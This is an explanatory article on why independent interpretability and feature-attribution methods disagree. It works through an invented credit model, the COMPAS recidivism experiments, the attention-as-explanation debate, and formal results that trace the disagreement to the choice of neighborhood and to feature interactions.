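# What disagreement between independent interpretability methods reveals about a model

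## What the methods measure and what it means for them to disagree

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network computes and what its outputs depend on. Its several families of methods developed largely separately, but researchers now often apply them to the same network, and the results frequently disagree. A disagreement may reflect something real in the network, a fault in one of the methods, or just a difference in what the two methods measure. To tell which, researchers need to know exactly what each method measures.

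### A network that refuses a loan

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. The numbers it receives are its input features, such as the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence in numerical form, or the columns of a loan application. Each layer multiplies the numbers it gets by a set of weights, adds up the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear rule, such as turning negative totals into zero. The list of numbers that a layer computes for one input is its activation, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers take as input. A researcher can therefore treat an activation deep in the network as a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network.

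A training algorithm, rather than a person, sets a model's weights by adjusting them until the outputs fit a large set of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that people therefore specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

An invented credit model, small enough to check by hand, will serve as an example. It takes three yes-or-no facts about an applicant: heavy debt, recent missed payments and a short credit history. Each is 1 if true and 0 if not. The network has one hidden layer of four units. Three of them copy the inputs, and the fourth is 1 only when the applicant has both heavy debt and missed payments. The output is a risk score:

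score = −5 + debt + missed + (2 × history) + (4 × both)

The lender refuses anyone whose score is above zero. An applicant with all three problems produces the activation (1, 1, 1, 1) and a score of 3, so the lender refuses them. An applicant with none of the problems scores −5. The last term creates an interaction, which means that the effect of one input feature depends on the value of another. Here, debt raises the score far more for an applicant who has also missed payments.

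In the United States, the lender has to explain why the network refused the first applicant. Since amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976, a creditor who turns someone down must state the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) notes that, under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered", but creditors don't have to use any particular method to find them.

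### What goes in, what comes out

Attribution methods are the most direct way to get such reasons. An attribution method takes the network and one input, often with a reference input for comparison, and returns a score for each input feature. Some methods compute gradients, that is, how steeply the output would rise if a feature rose slightly. Others replace features and watch the output change. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one of the second kind for refusal notices, and Shanklin and colleagues take it apart. The procedure, Baseline Shapley, starts from the profile of an approved applicant and switches the factors one at a time to the refused applicant's values. It records how far each switch moves the score, then averages over every order in which the switches could happen. That average is its target quantity, the exact thing the method estimates, whatever name people give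 to the result. "Importance" is only a name, and several different quantities go by it:

| Input feature | Rise in score when added to the approved profile | Fall in score when removed from the refused applicant | Baseline Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debt | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Missed payments | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Short history | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A short credit history is the most important factor in one column and the least important in the other two, even though all nine numbers are correct.

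A probe works on activations instead of inputs. The researcher collects activations from one layer for many inputs, labels each with a property of interest, and trains a small classifier to predict the label. The classifier's accuracy estimates how well a classifier of that type can read the property from that layer. In the loan example, a regulator might train a probe to pick out applicants under 25. The probe could do quite well even though the network has no column for age, because young people tend to have short credit histories. Barez and colleagues stress that high accuracy on any probe shows that the information is present, but not whether the network uses it.

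A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels on a large collection of activations from one place in the model being studied. It learns a dictionary of directions, called latents, and rebuilds each activation h by adding together a few of them. The dictionary usually has many more latents than the activation has units. In the standard version, training minimizes ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where ĥ is the rebuilt activation, z lists how strongly each latent is active, and λ sets how heavily training penalizes that activity. The target quantity is the dictionary that best balances accurate rebuilding against few active latents on that collection of activations. People, or other language models, then name each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it. An SAE might split the refused applicant's (1, 1, 1, 1) into (1, 1, 0, 1) plus (0, 0, 1, 0), and a researcher might label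 the two latents "overstretched" and "new to credit".

None of this changes the network. In an intervention, the researcher alters something inside the network and measures what happens to the output. Ablation removes a part or sets it to a neutral value, such as zero or its average. Activation patching replaces the part's value with the one it had in a run on another input. The target quantity is the change in one chosen output measure, for one part and one replacement value, and it can shift if the measure, part or value changes. Setting the fourth unit of the credit model to zero lowers the score from 3 to −1, and the applicant gets the loan. Setting the debt unit to zero lowers the score only to 2. But removing the debt from the application lowers it by 5 points, to −2, because the fourth unit then falls to zero as well.

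Researchers combine many interventions to find a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that they think carries out one behavior. One common search works backwards from the output, replaces the signal on each connection in turn, and discards the connection if the output hardly changes, which leaves a diagram of the connections that matter. The goal is usually a small subset that preserves the behavior when everything outside it is set to reference values. In the credit model, the debt, missed-payments and fourth units form such a subset, because setting the history unit to zero gives a score of 1, which is still a refusal. Circuits in real models are less complete, and typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in behavior, according to Barez and colleagues.

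The newest family consists of learned explainers, which are language models that take an activation from another model and a question in ordinary language, and write an answer. To train one, researchers need activations whose content they already know, so they write prompts to produce that content. One prompt that Barez and colleagues cite tells a model to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The explainer learns to match the resulting activation with a description of a self-assured assistant. Its target quantity is therefore the text that its training examples would pair with such an activation. Given the refused applicant's activation, it might write that the applicant has too much debt and has fallen behind on payments. That would be true of the applicant but could still be a poor account of the network, because an explainer can guess the input and base its answer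 on that guess. Recent studies have found this shortcut to be common.

### When two results conflict

Two results conflict when they cannot both be true of the same target quantity. By this standard, many apparent disagreements are not conflicts. The columns of the table rank the applicant's problems differently but do not contradict one another. A probe that detects age in the credit model is also compatible with an attribution method that does not list age. Many pairs of counterfactual explanations, which describe the smallest change to an input that would alter the decision, are compatible too. For example, the applicant could get the loan either by clearing the debt or by having a clean payment record. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that even a single method can return several different explanations for the same model and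 case.

Two programs would be in real conflict if both estimated the Baseline Shapley value of debt for the same applicant and the same approved profile, and one returned 3 while the other returned 1, because at least one would have to be wrong.

Much of the literature uses "disagreement" more loosely. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) call explanations incompatible whenever different explainers contradict each other in the same setting. They expect this of two popular attribution methods, LIME and SHAP, even when both are faithful to the model, because the two rest on different assumptions. *GRANITE* (2026), which looks for regions of the data where explanations agree, is stricter. It fixes the behavior under study and the type of influence, then counts two explanations as disagreeing if they differ because of how they fill in missing features or treat interactions.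 Even under this definition, two explanations can disagree and both be correct. For example, an analyst can replace the applicant's debt with that of an approved applicant or with the average over everyone who applied. The two replacements usually give different numbers because they answer different questions, and both answers can be correct. US credit rules allow this choice and give two methods as examples, one that compares the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score and one that uses all applicants for the comparison.

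It is not always clear whether two methods are measuring different things or measuring the same thing with different success. Shanklin and colleagues accept that a difference in the choice of reference can be either. If a lender has settled on "compared with a typical approved applicant" and two analysts pick different profiles to represent that person, they are measuring the same thing with different success, but if nobody has settled on a comparison, they are measuring different things. Agreement is also a matter of degree, and researchers score it, for instance by counting how many top-ranked features two methods share.

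### Where a conflict can come from

An apparent conflict can have four sources, and more than one may be at work in the same case.

*The methods measure different things.* Here the conflict disappears once someone writes down both target quantities. The mismatch is easy to miss because it often lies between what a method measured and what its user claimed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on the statistics of the field, gives the example of a researcher who shows that a concept can be read from activations and reports this as evidence that the network computes it. An ablation with no effect then refutes only the claim about what the network computes, though it will seem to refute the probe result too. More computing power will not settle such a case, because someone has to decide which question matters for the purpose at hand.

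*At least one method is in error.* The error may be noise. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) mentions an approximate SHAP explanation that gives two different sets of important features when generated with two different random seeds. Repeated runs expose noise but not bias, which is error in the same direction every time. For example, the standard SAE penalty grows with the size of z, so latents come out weaker than they should even when the pattern they track is plainly there. A method may also rest on a bad assumption. LIME and SHAP often query the network on combinations of features that hardly occur in real data, and a network's output on an impossible applicant may be a poor guide to how it handles real ones. An artifact is a part of an explanation that comes from one of these errors rather than from the model.

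*Each method captures only part of the model's structure.* Suppose one analyst follows the debt column of the credit model to its own unit and finds that debt adds 1 point to the refused applicant's score. Another follows it to the fourth unit and finds that it adds 4. If each claims to have found how debt raises the score, they contradict each other, but debt raises it through both routes. Interactions between features can cause similar conflicts. Removing either debt or missed payments alone lowers the score by 5 points, but removing both lowers it by only 6, which a list with one number per feature cannot express. Such conflicts carry information about the model. Bove and colleagues observe that explanations for two nearly identical cases may differ because the model's behavior changes abruptly between them. They also observe that some auditors treat disagreement between attribution methods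 as a sign of a fragile classifier and begin their search for faults there.

*Several incompatible descriptions fit equally well.* The circuit given above for the credit model had three parts: the debt, missed-payments and fourth units. The history and fourth units alone, with the other two set to zero, also produce a score of 1 and a refusal. Removing any unit from either circuit makes the refusal disappear. So one analyst can report that credit history played no part in the refusal, and another that it was indispensable. Both have met the standard they set, which was to find a set of units that produces the refusal and contains nothing superfluous. An explanation is identifiable when only one candidate meets the stated standards, so the explanation here is not identifiable. Combining the two circuits does not meet the standard, because the combination contains superfluous units. A stricter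 standard can help. If a circuit must reproduce the score of 3 as well as the refusal, both candidates fail and only the full set of four units passes.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws a similar division from statistics, separating four problems: estimation error, explanations of a form that cannot fit the system well, several explanations that fit equally well, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. It treats the third as the deepest, because standard statistical practice deals with estimation error, and better estimates of uncertainty do not by themselves reduce the number of explanations that fit. The list has no separate category for results that each capture part of a real structure. They deserve one because they are the cases where two conflicting results are more informative together than either is alone.

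### Why there is no answer key

A lender can check its credit model's predictions by waiting a few years to see who defaults, but it has no similar record for checking explanations of those predictions. The training data contain applications and outcomes, but not which considerations the network should combine, or how. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) shows different explainers producing contradictory explanations of a single network that predicts diabetes, and notes that researchers have no reliable set of true explanations to compare them with.

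A researcher with access to the network can look up every weight and activation, so no information is missing at that level. The credit model fits on one line, so its full formula can serve as the explanation. For a model with billions of weights, a person needs a shorter description, and any shorter description leaves something out.

Researchers differ on whether a correct short description exists. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, argues that there is a ground truth, the causal model that governs the system, and that the field's disputes should not be blamed on its absence when it is only hard to reach. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that a network has no single correct explanation, but that which explanation is best becomes an objective matter once the researcher fixes which questions it must answer, what form it may take and how to measure its errors. Barez and colleagues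 leave the issue open. Under any of these views, someone with two conflicting results has nowhere to look up the right one, so the difference between the views matters less to them than it might seem.

Two widely used tests grade an explanation by deleting features and measuring the model's score. Comprehensiveness removes the features the explanation names and rewards a large fall in the score. Sufficiency keeps only those features and rewards a score that stays high. Suppose a refusal notice has room for two reasons. If it names debt and missed payments, keeping only those gives a score of 1 and removing them gives −3. If it names debt and short history, keeping only those gives −2 and removing them gives −4. The first notice does better on sufficiency, and the second does better on comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between these two tests, and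 between each of them and a third. They conclude that the tests are based on different views of what an explanation claims about the model, and that the choice of test must depend on how someone will use the explanation. This freedom to choose can be abused. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* warns of explanations that suggest a model did not rely on a protected attribute, such as race, when that attribute in fact determined the prediction.

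Once an analyst has chosen a target quantity, they can sometimes compute it exactly and use the result to check an approximate program. For the credit model, eight runs, one for each combination of its three inputs, give the exact Baseline Shapley values. The number of runs doubles with each added input, though, so this soon becomes impractical. Researchers can also test a method on a small network whose mechanism they know in advance, but how well the method works on a large trained network remains uncertain. For a network of realistic size, often the only check left is to compare the method with a second one that rests on different assumptions, and even agreement proves little if both share the same fault.

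## Six attribution methods on one recidivism model

Many data scientists already compare methods in this way. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always run more than one attribution method on the same prediction, and 21 said they often find that the results disagree.

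The interviewees mostly judged disagreement by rankings. They looked at whether two methods picked the same top features, put them in the same order and gave them the same sign (the direction in which a feature pushes the output). All but one said the scores themselves were not comparable, because LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP reports Shapley values. They still expected the rankings to match, but the loan example shows why they might not.

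### The experiment

Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement. Their main example uses data on 4,937 criminal defendants and COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates for judges how likely a defendant is to reoffend. They trained a neural network with four hidden layers to imitate COMPAS by predicting whether it rates a defendant as high or low risk. The network receives seven features: age, sex, race, number of prior crimes, time spent in jail, whether the charge was a felony, and whether the defendant reoffended within two years.

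They applied six attribution methods:

- LIME makes many altered copies of the input, fits a linear model to the network's outputs on them and reports the coefficients.
- KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, like those in the loan example.
- The gradient method reports how steeply the output rises with each feature.
- Gradient times input multiplies that slope by the feature's value.
- SmoothGrad averages the slope over copies of the input with random noise added.
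- Integrated gradients averages the slope along a path from a reference input to the real one, then multiplies it by how far the feature moved.

Seven features have only 128 possible combinations, so KernelSHAP could use them all and return exact Shapley values. For the other methods that rely on sampling, the team raised the number of samples until the scores stopped changing much. Random noise is therefore unlikely to explain the results on COMPAS.

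### Four ways to score agreement

Suppose two methods explain the same prediction, and each ranks five features by the size of their scores. These rankings are invented:

| Input feature | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior crimes | 1st, raises risk | 1st, raises risk |
| Age | 2nd, lowers risk | 3rd, lowers risk |
| Time in jail | 3rd, raises risk | 2nd, lowers risk |
| Charge | 4th, raises risk | 5th, raises risk |
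| Sex | 5th, raises risk | 4th, raises risk |

Three of the measures use only the top k features, here the top four. *Feature agreement* is the share of those features that appear in both lists. The lists share prior crimes, age and time in jail, so the score is 3/4, or 0.75. *Sign agreement* counts a shared feature only if both methods give it the same sign. The methods give time in jail different signs, so the score is 0.5. *Rank agreement* counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. Only prior crimes does, so the score is 0.25.

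*Rank correlation* compares the full order of the features. Krishna and colleagues use Spearman's formula, 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between a feature's two positions and n is the number of features. The result is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. In the example, four of the five features move by one place, so the result is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8.

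The same two explanations can therefore score anywhere from 0.25 to 0.8. The measures also have different chance levels. Two random orders of n features have an expected feature agreement of k/n and an expected rank agreement of 1/n. For COMPAS, Krishna and colleagues mostly used the top five of seven features. Random orders would average a feature agreement of 0.71, and no two lists could score below 0.6. The fairly high feature agreement they report for COMPAS is therefore weak evidence that the methods agree.

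### Results on defendants, news and photographs

The six methods form 15 pairs. In 10 of these pairs, the two methods' feature rankings were negatively correlated for some of the 1,482 defendants in the test set. For those defendants, features that one method ranked near the top tended to rank near the bottom under the other.

Gradient and SmoothGrad consistently agreed strongly, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients, but any method from the first pair disagreed strongly with any method from the second. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, reproduced the disagreement on COMPAS and attributed it mainly to how the methods measure effects, including the reference value they use, and much less to differences in quality. When they compared the methods one feature at a time across all defendants, the methods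 that do more than report a plain gradient correlated highly. Two methods can therefore agree on which defendants a feature matters most for and still disagree on which feature matters most for one defendant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, treats disagreement as informative only when the methods share choices such as the reference input and the way they alter features.

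For text, Krishna and colleagues trained a network to sort news sentences into four topics, with each word as a feature. They compared the top 11 words, a quarter of the average sentence. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs, compared with about 0.02 by chance. This measure is strict, because moving a single word from first place to last shifts every other word and reduces rank agreement to zero. Feature agreement was higher for some pairs, reaching 0.61 for gradient and gradient times input, against about 0.25 by chance, although this pair had disagreed strongly on the defendants.

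On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of only 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may depend on how finely the image is divided, because the first two methods scored whole regions and the other two scored single pixels. But the two pairs differ in method as well as in what they scored, and integrated gradients and SmoothGrad also disagreed on COMPAS, which has no pixels.

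### Does disagreement grow with complexity?

Krishna and colleagues suggest that attribution methods may disagree more on complex models. A complex model is harder to approximate, and its features' contributions are harder to separate, so each method may be more likely to miss the true explanation in its own way. The researchers also trained a logistic regression on the COMPAS data, and both types of model on data about 1,000 German loan applicants. They report that disagreement on both datasets was similar or stronger for the network than for the logistic regression.

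This is weak evidence that model complexity causes disagreement. A logistic regression is just a weighted sum passed through a fixed curve, so it contains very little to approximate or separate. Yet the pairs of gradient-based methods that disagreed strongly on the network also disagreed strongly on the regression, which means complexity cannot be the main cause of their disagreement. Both models reached 84% accuracy on COMPAS, so the network may have learned little that the regression had not. The team also found similar levels of disagreement for two tree-based models, but it could compare only LIME and KernelSHAP on them because they have no gradients.

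Krishna and colleagues raise a rival explanation, the number of input features. The methods disagreed more on the loan data, with 20 features, than on COMPAS, with 7. Part of the drop in rank agreement is arithmetic, because the level expected by chance falls from 0.14 to 0.05. But the number of features can't explain a difference between two models trained on the same data. The news experiment doesn't help decide between the explanations, because it changed the model, the number of features and the kind of data at once.

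A controlled test would keep the data fixed, raise the complexity in steps and train many models at each step, because a single training run may be unusual. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2023) shows how much runs can vary. The researchers trained 100 small networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 larger ones on news text. Networks trained on the same dataset differed only in their random starting weights. For each network, the researchers ranked ten pairs of methods from most to least agreeing. When they scored agreement by shared top features, the rankings from two networks correlated at only about 0.65 on average, and they were no more stable for the small networks than for the larger ones. The rankings show which pairs disagree most, not how much they disagree overall, but their instability casts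 doubt on any conclusion drawn from one network per dataset.

Two studies of text come closer to a fair comparison. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021) applied five attribution methods to two kinds of network on the same five datasets. It measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average was 0.43 for a one-layer recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and 0.11 for DistilBERT, a small transformer. This large gap is in the direction Krishna and colleagues suggest, but DistilBERT had also been trained earlier on other text, so complexity was not the only difference.

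Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied attention, a mechanism that gives each position in a text a weight and uses those weights to average the network's activations. In a recurrent network trained to tell hockey posts from baseball posts, the correlation between attention weights and gradients was about 0.1. When they replaced only the recurrent part with one that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65, while accuracy on tasks of this kind stayed comparable. They suspect that the recurrent network mixes information from neighboring words before it assigns the weights, so a high weight at one position may reflect words elsewhere.

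This points to interactions between features, a narrower property than complexity. *GRANITE* similarly proposes that methods that remove features give consistent explanations when the features neither interact nor depend on one another. A large model with few interactions might then produce less disagreement than a small model with many. Complexity would also need a definition before anyone could test it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) cites work that uses the shape of a model's decision boundary and finds that explanations become more uncertain as the boundary becomes more intricate.

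### Agreement as a test of correctness

Practitioners have no settled way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and engineers pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network. For each pair of methods, the study used the defendant for whom the two rankings correlated best, yet participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases. When explanations disagreed, participants often chose the method with the more recent paper or the better theory, or the explanation that matched their intuition. One participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data. With another method, the participant might not have seen this sign.

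Jain and Wallace argued against reading attention weights as explanations, relying partly on the tempting rule that a method can be trusted if it agrees with others. People often display the weights as a heatmap over the words, as if the highlighted words caused the output. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if those words did cause the output, the weights should correlate with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word. For recurrent networks the correlations were mostly modest, while gradients and deletion generally agreed better with each other. They did not treat those two measures as the truth and accepted that nobody can say exactly how high the correlation should be.

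Their second argument was that very different weights could produce the same output. In one negative movie review, the network put most weight on "waste". Jain and Wallace found other weights that emphasized "was" and left the prediction unchanged. They argued that if both sets of weights give the same result, neither can be the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the second argument. They objected that the alternative weights came from a separate search on each text, not from a trained network, and that the existence of another explanation doesn't make the first one false. For a fairer test, they trained whole networks to give the same predictions with different attention weights, which worked to some extent. They then fixed each set of weights in a simpler network that saw every word in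 isolation. On movie reviews, this network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 0.91 with the original weights and 0.70 with the alternative weights. The original weights evidently held useful information about the words, even though other weights could support the same predictions. One of their four datasets, on types of anemia, showed no such gap.

They also tried giving every position equal attention weight. On the hockey and baseball task, where Jain and Wallace had found the lowest correlations, the score fell only from 0.94 to 0.93. If the weights hardly affect the output, we have little reason to expect them to match a measure of what does affect it. This can't explain all the low correlations, because attention mattered more on some other tasks.

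Neely and colleagues reject the premise, which Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted, that low agreement with other methods counts against attention. If it did, it would count against the other methods as well. On DistilBERT, attention had an average correlation of 0.17 with the five attribution methods, while those methods averaged only 0.11 with one another. By that standard, at most one of them could be close to correct. Neely and colleagues conclude that the standard is wrong, because a ranking captures only a small part of what a model does, and several different rankings may be equally faithful. They still use agreement scores to show that methods with similar names are not interchangeable. For example, two methods with SHAP in their names had an average correlation of 0.28.

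Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, looked at which words the methods rank highest. They trained DistilBERT to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and took the top four words from each of six methods. About a tenth of the top words from gradient times input and integrated gradients were punctuation marks. Nearly every example contained two full stops, one after each sentence, so full stops could hardly help the model tell the three cases apart. The preference looks like an artifact of the methods, though Kamp and colleagues suggest that it may indicate roughly where in the sentence the important words are.

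Some disagreements were over which word in a phrase mattered. In phrases such as "the ships" that several methods had marked as important, the gradient method picked the noun 99% of the time, while gradient times input picked "the" in about half of those cases. A word-by-word comparison can count this as disagreement even though both methods found the same phrase. When Kamp and colleagues compared phrases instead, average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69, on a scale where 0.5 means that two methods share nothing. Some of the rise occurred because phrases are easier to match by chance, since random choices would score 0.54 for words and 0.57 for phrases.

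Kamp and colleagues cautiously defend agreement as a sign of faithfulness. Scientists trust a result more when different approaches confirm it, so a method that disagrees with most others is more likely to be the faulty one. They therefore suspect that gradient times input and integrated gradients are faulty, since these often agreed with other methods no better than with randomly shuffled versions of their own scores. The argument assumes that the methods are independent, as they acknowledge, but attribution methods often aren't. SmoothGrad is an average of gradients, so its agreement with the gradient method adds little evidence. Adding close variants of one method could also change which methods form the majority.

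Neely and colleagues recommend testing each explanation directly against the model's behavior, but Shanklin and colleagues proved that such tests can disagree too. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* compares tests for explanations of classifiers that use tabular data and finds that they don't agree on which explanations are most faithful. Tests also disagree about explanations that language models write in words. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two tests gave opposite results on 48% of explanations for a set of commonsense questions, averaged over four models, which is about as often as two coin tosses would differ.

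*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes a way to choose between the tests. It defines a test's diagnosticity as the probability that the test ranks the more faithful of two explanations higher. Measuring this requires knowing in advance which explanation is more faithful, so the study uses random explanations as the less faithful ones. This can rule out useless tests, but a test that reliably ranks random explanations lower may still fail to separate two plausible ones.

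## Why attribution methods disagree, worked out on small functions

Since the tests disagree too, some researchers have tried to work out mathematically why attribution methods conflict. Functions with a few inputs are enough to show the main causes, and readers can check the numbers by hand.

For f = 2a + b at a = 1 and b = 4, the output is 6. The gradient is (2, 1), which ranks a first because a small increase in a raises the output twice as much as the same increase in b. Gradient times input is (2, 4), which ranks b first because b contributes 4 of the 6. The rankings differ even though the function has no interactions and both results are exact, which is why methods could disagree on Krishna and colleagues' logistic regression as well as on their network.

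The gradient's ranking also depends on units. Suppose b is a debt recorded in thousands of dollars, with a value of 4. If we record it in units of 4 thousand dollars instead, the input becomes 1 and its weight becomes 4. Every output stays the same, but the gradient is now (2, 4) and ranks b first. Gradient times input is (2, 4) in either unit.

### Eight methods as one fitting problem

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that the same split runs through a larger group of methods. They prove that eight popular methods all fit a simple model to the network around one input. Each method solves

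g* = argmin over g in G of E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

Here f is the network, x₀ is the input to explain, and ξ is a random change to that input. The distribution Z determines which changes are likely, and so defines the neighborhood. The loss ℓ measures how badly the simple model g fits the network on the changed input. G is the set of simple models allowed, in this case linear ones. The coefficients of the best one, g*, are the feature scores.

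The eight methods differ only in the neighborhood and the loss. Some losses compare the outputs of the two models, and others compare their slopes. The eight also include C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous inputs, and occlusion, which sets one feature at a time to zero and records the change in output.

| Method | Changed copies of the input | What the fit compares | Scores for f = 2a + b |
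|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tiny random noise added to each feature | Slopes | (2, 1) |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise added to each feature | Slopes | (2, 1) |
| C-LIME | Random noise added to each feature | Outputs | (2, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 | Slopes | (2, 4) |
| Gradient times input | Whole input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Slopes | (2, 4) |
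| LIME | Random sets of features set to zero, with copies near the original counting more | Outputs | (2, 4) |
| KernelSHAP | Random sets of features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs | (2, 4) |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to zero | Outputs | (2, 4) |

The last five methods multiply each feature by a number and fit the simple model to these multipliers instead of to the changed features. If s multiplies a and t multiplies b, the output on a changed copy is 2 × (1 × s) + (4 × t), or 2s + 4t, so the coefficients are 2 and 4. In general, for a linear model with weights w, the first three methods return w and the other five return w times x. Han and colleagues point out that these five would also return w if they fitted the simple model to the changed features.

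The same grouping appears in real networks. Han and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 demographic, economic and health factors, and explained 100 of its predictions. Gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, and the five multiplying methods gave scores similar to each other. The gradient-based methods had split the same way on COMPAS. The grouping fits the news sentences less well, since gradient and gradient times input agreed fairly often on the top words. This may be because a word usually enters a network as a list of numbers, so researchers have to combine the scores for those numbers into one, a step the formula does not cover.

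Methods in the same group can still disagree when the function is curved. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* gives the example f = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The output climbs quickly from 0 and then flattens out, so by x = 1 it has reached 0.993 but its slope is only 0.034. Gradient times input therefore gives x a score of 0.034, while integrated gradients gives it 0.993. If the model also had a second feature that both methods scored at 0.5, they would rank the two features in opposite orders.

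### No neighborhood suits every purpose

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d(f, G) be the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation g* fits the network in one neighborhood of x₀, its largest error in some other neighborhood of x₀ is at least d(f, G).

The proof starts from the input where g* fits worst. The error of g* there is at least d(f, G), because no simple model has a smaller worst-case error than that. The second neighborhood is the straight line from x₀ to that input.

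For example, let f(x) = x² for x between −1 and 1, and measure error as the absolute difference between outputs. The straight line with the smallest maximum error is the constant ½, which is never off by more than ½. The gradient at x = 0 instead gives the constant 0, which is almost exact near x = 0 but off by 1 at both ends.

The theorem is limited because the second neighborhood may extend far from any input that matters to the user. If the network is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules out nothing, so it can't explain the disagreement over 2a + b.

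The choice of neighborhood also largely determines which method does best in tests of explanations. Han and colleagues changed the features that each method ranked lowest in the life-expectancy network and checked how little the output moved. The five multiplying methods did best when these features were set to zero, while gradient and SmoothGrad did best when random noise was added instead.

Han and colleagues propose choosing methods whose explanations recover the model exactly whenever the model is simple enough. This rule favors gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME for continuous data, and LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion for yes-or-no data. It works if the user wants to know the model's weights. But for someone who wants to know why the output of 2a + b was 6 and not 0, a better explanation is (2, 4), the amounts that 2a and b added to the output.

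### Dividing the credit for an interaction

The linear example has no interactions. *GRANITE* uses a slightly larger function that does:

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄

X₁ follows a bell curve around 0. X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. X₄ follows a bell curve around the value of X₃, so the two are correlated. For the input x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 2, the output is 6 + 1 + 4 = 11. The average output over all the data is 0.

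There are at least three reasonable ways to measure how much X₁ contributed:

- *On its own.* Fix X₁ at 2 and let the other features vary as they do in the data. X₂ is equally often 1 and −1, so 3X₁X₂ averages out and the effect is 0.
- *Given everything else.* Fix the other features at their actual values, then compare the output at X₁ = 2 with the average output as X₁ varies. The effect is 6.
- *Shapley value.* X₁ contributes 0 in the orders where it comes before X₂ and 6 in the others, so the average is 3.

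All three numbers are correct. A technique called functional decomposition shows where they come from. It splits a function's output into a constant, a part for each single feature, a part for each pair, and so on. Let v(S) be the average output when only the features in the set S are fixed at their actual values. The part that belongs to a group S and to no smaller group is

Δ(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) v(L), summed over every subset L of S

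where |S| is the number of features in S. For X₁ and X₂ together, this is v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅) = 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6. All three measures start with the feature's own part and add some fraction of every interaction it takes part in. The first measure adds none of it, the third adds 1/|S| of it, and the second adds all of it.

From this, *GRANITE* derives a theorem. If two methods fill in missing features the same way and explain the same output, the difference between their scores for feature i is

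φ₁(i) − φ₂(i) = Σ (w₁ − w₂) Δ(S), summed over every group S that contains i and at least one other feature

where w₁ and w₂ are the fractions that the two methods use. The disagreement is a weighted sum of the model's interactions and contains nothing else.

In the loan example, too, heavy debt scored 1, 5 and 3 because the three methods added none, all and half of its 4-point interaction with missed payments to its own 1 point. A short credit history interacts with nothing, so its three scores were equal. The gap between two of these scores therefore measures how strongly a feature interacts with others in that case. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a feature has no interactions, because interactions with opposite signs can cancel.

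### Splitting the data until the methods agree

If interactions cause the measures to disagree, removing the interactions should end the disagreement. When X₂ = 1, the function becomes 3X₁ + X₃ + 2X₄, and all three measures give X₁ an effect of 6. When X₂ = −1, all three would give −6 for the same value of X₁. The earlier answer of 0 was the average of these two effects.

The methods now agree, but X₂'s score falls to zero because X₂ never varies within a region. Its Shapley value over all the data was 3. Its influence now appears only in the rule that defines the regions, so a reader who looked at the scores without that rule would conclude that X₂ didn't matter.

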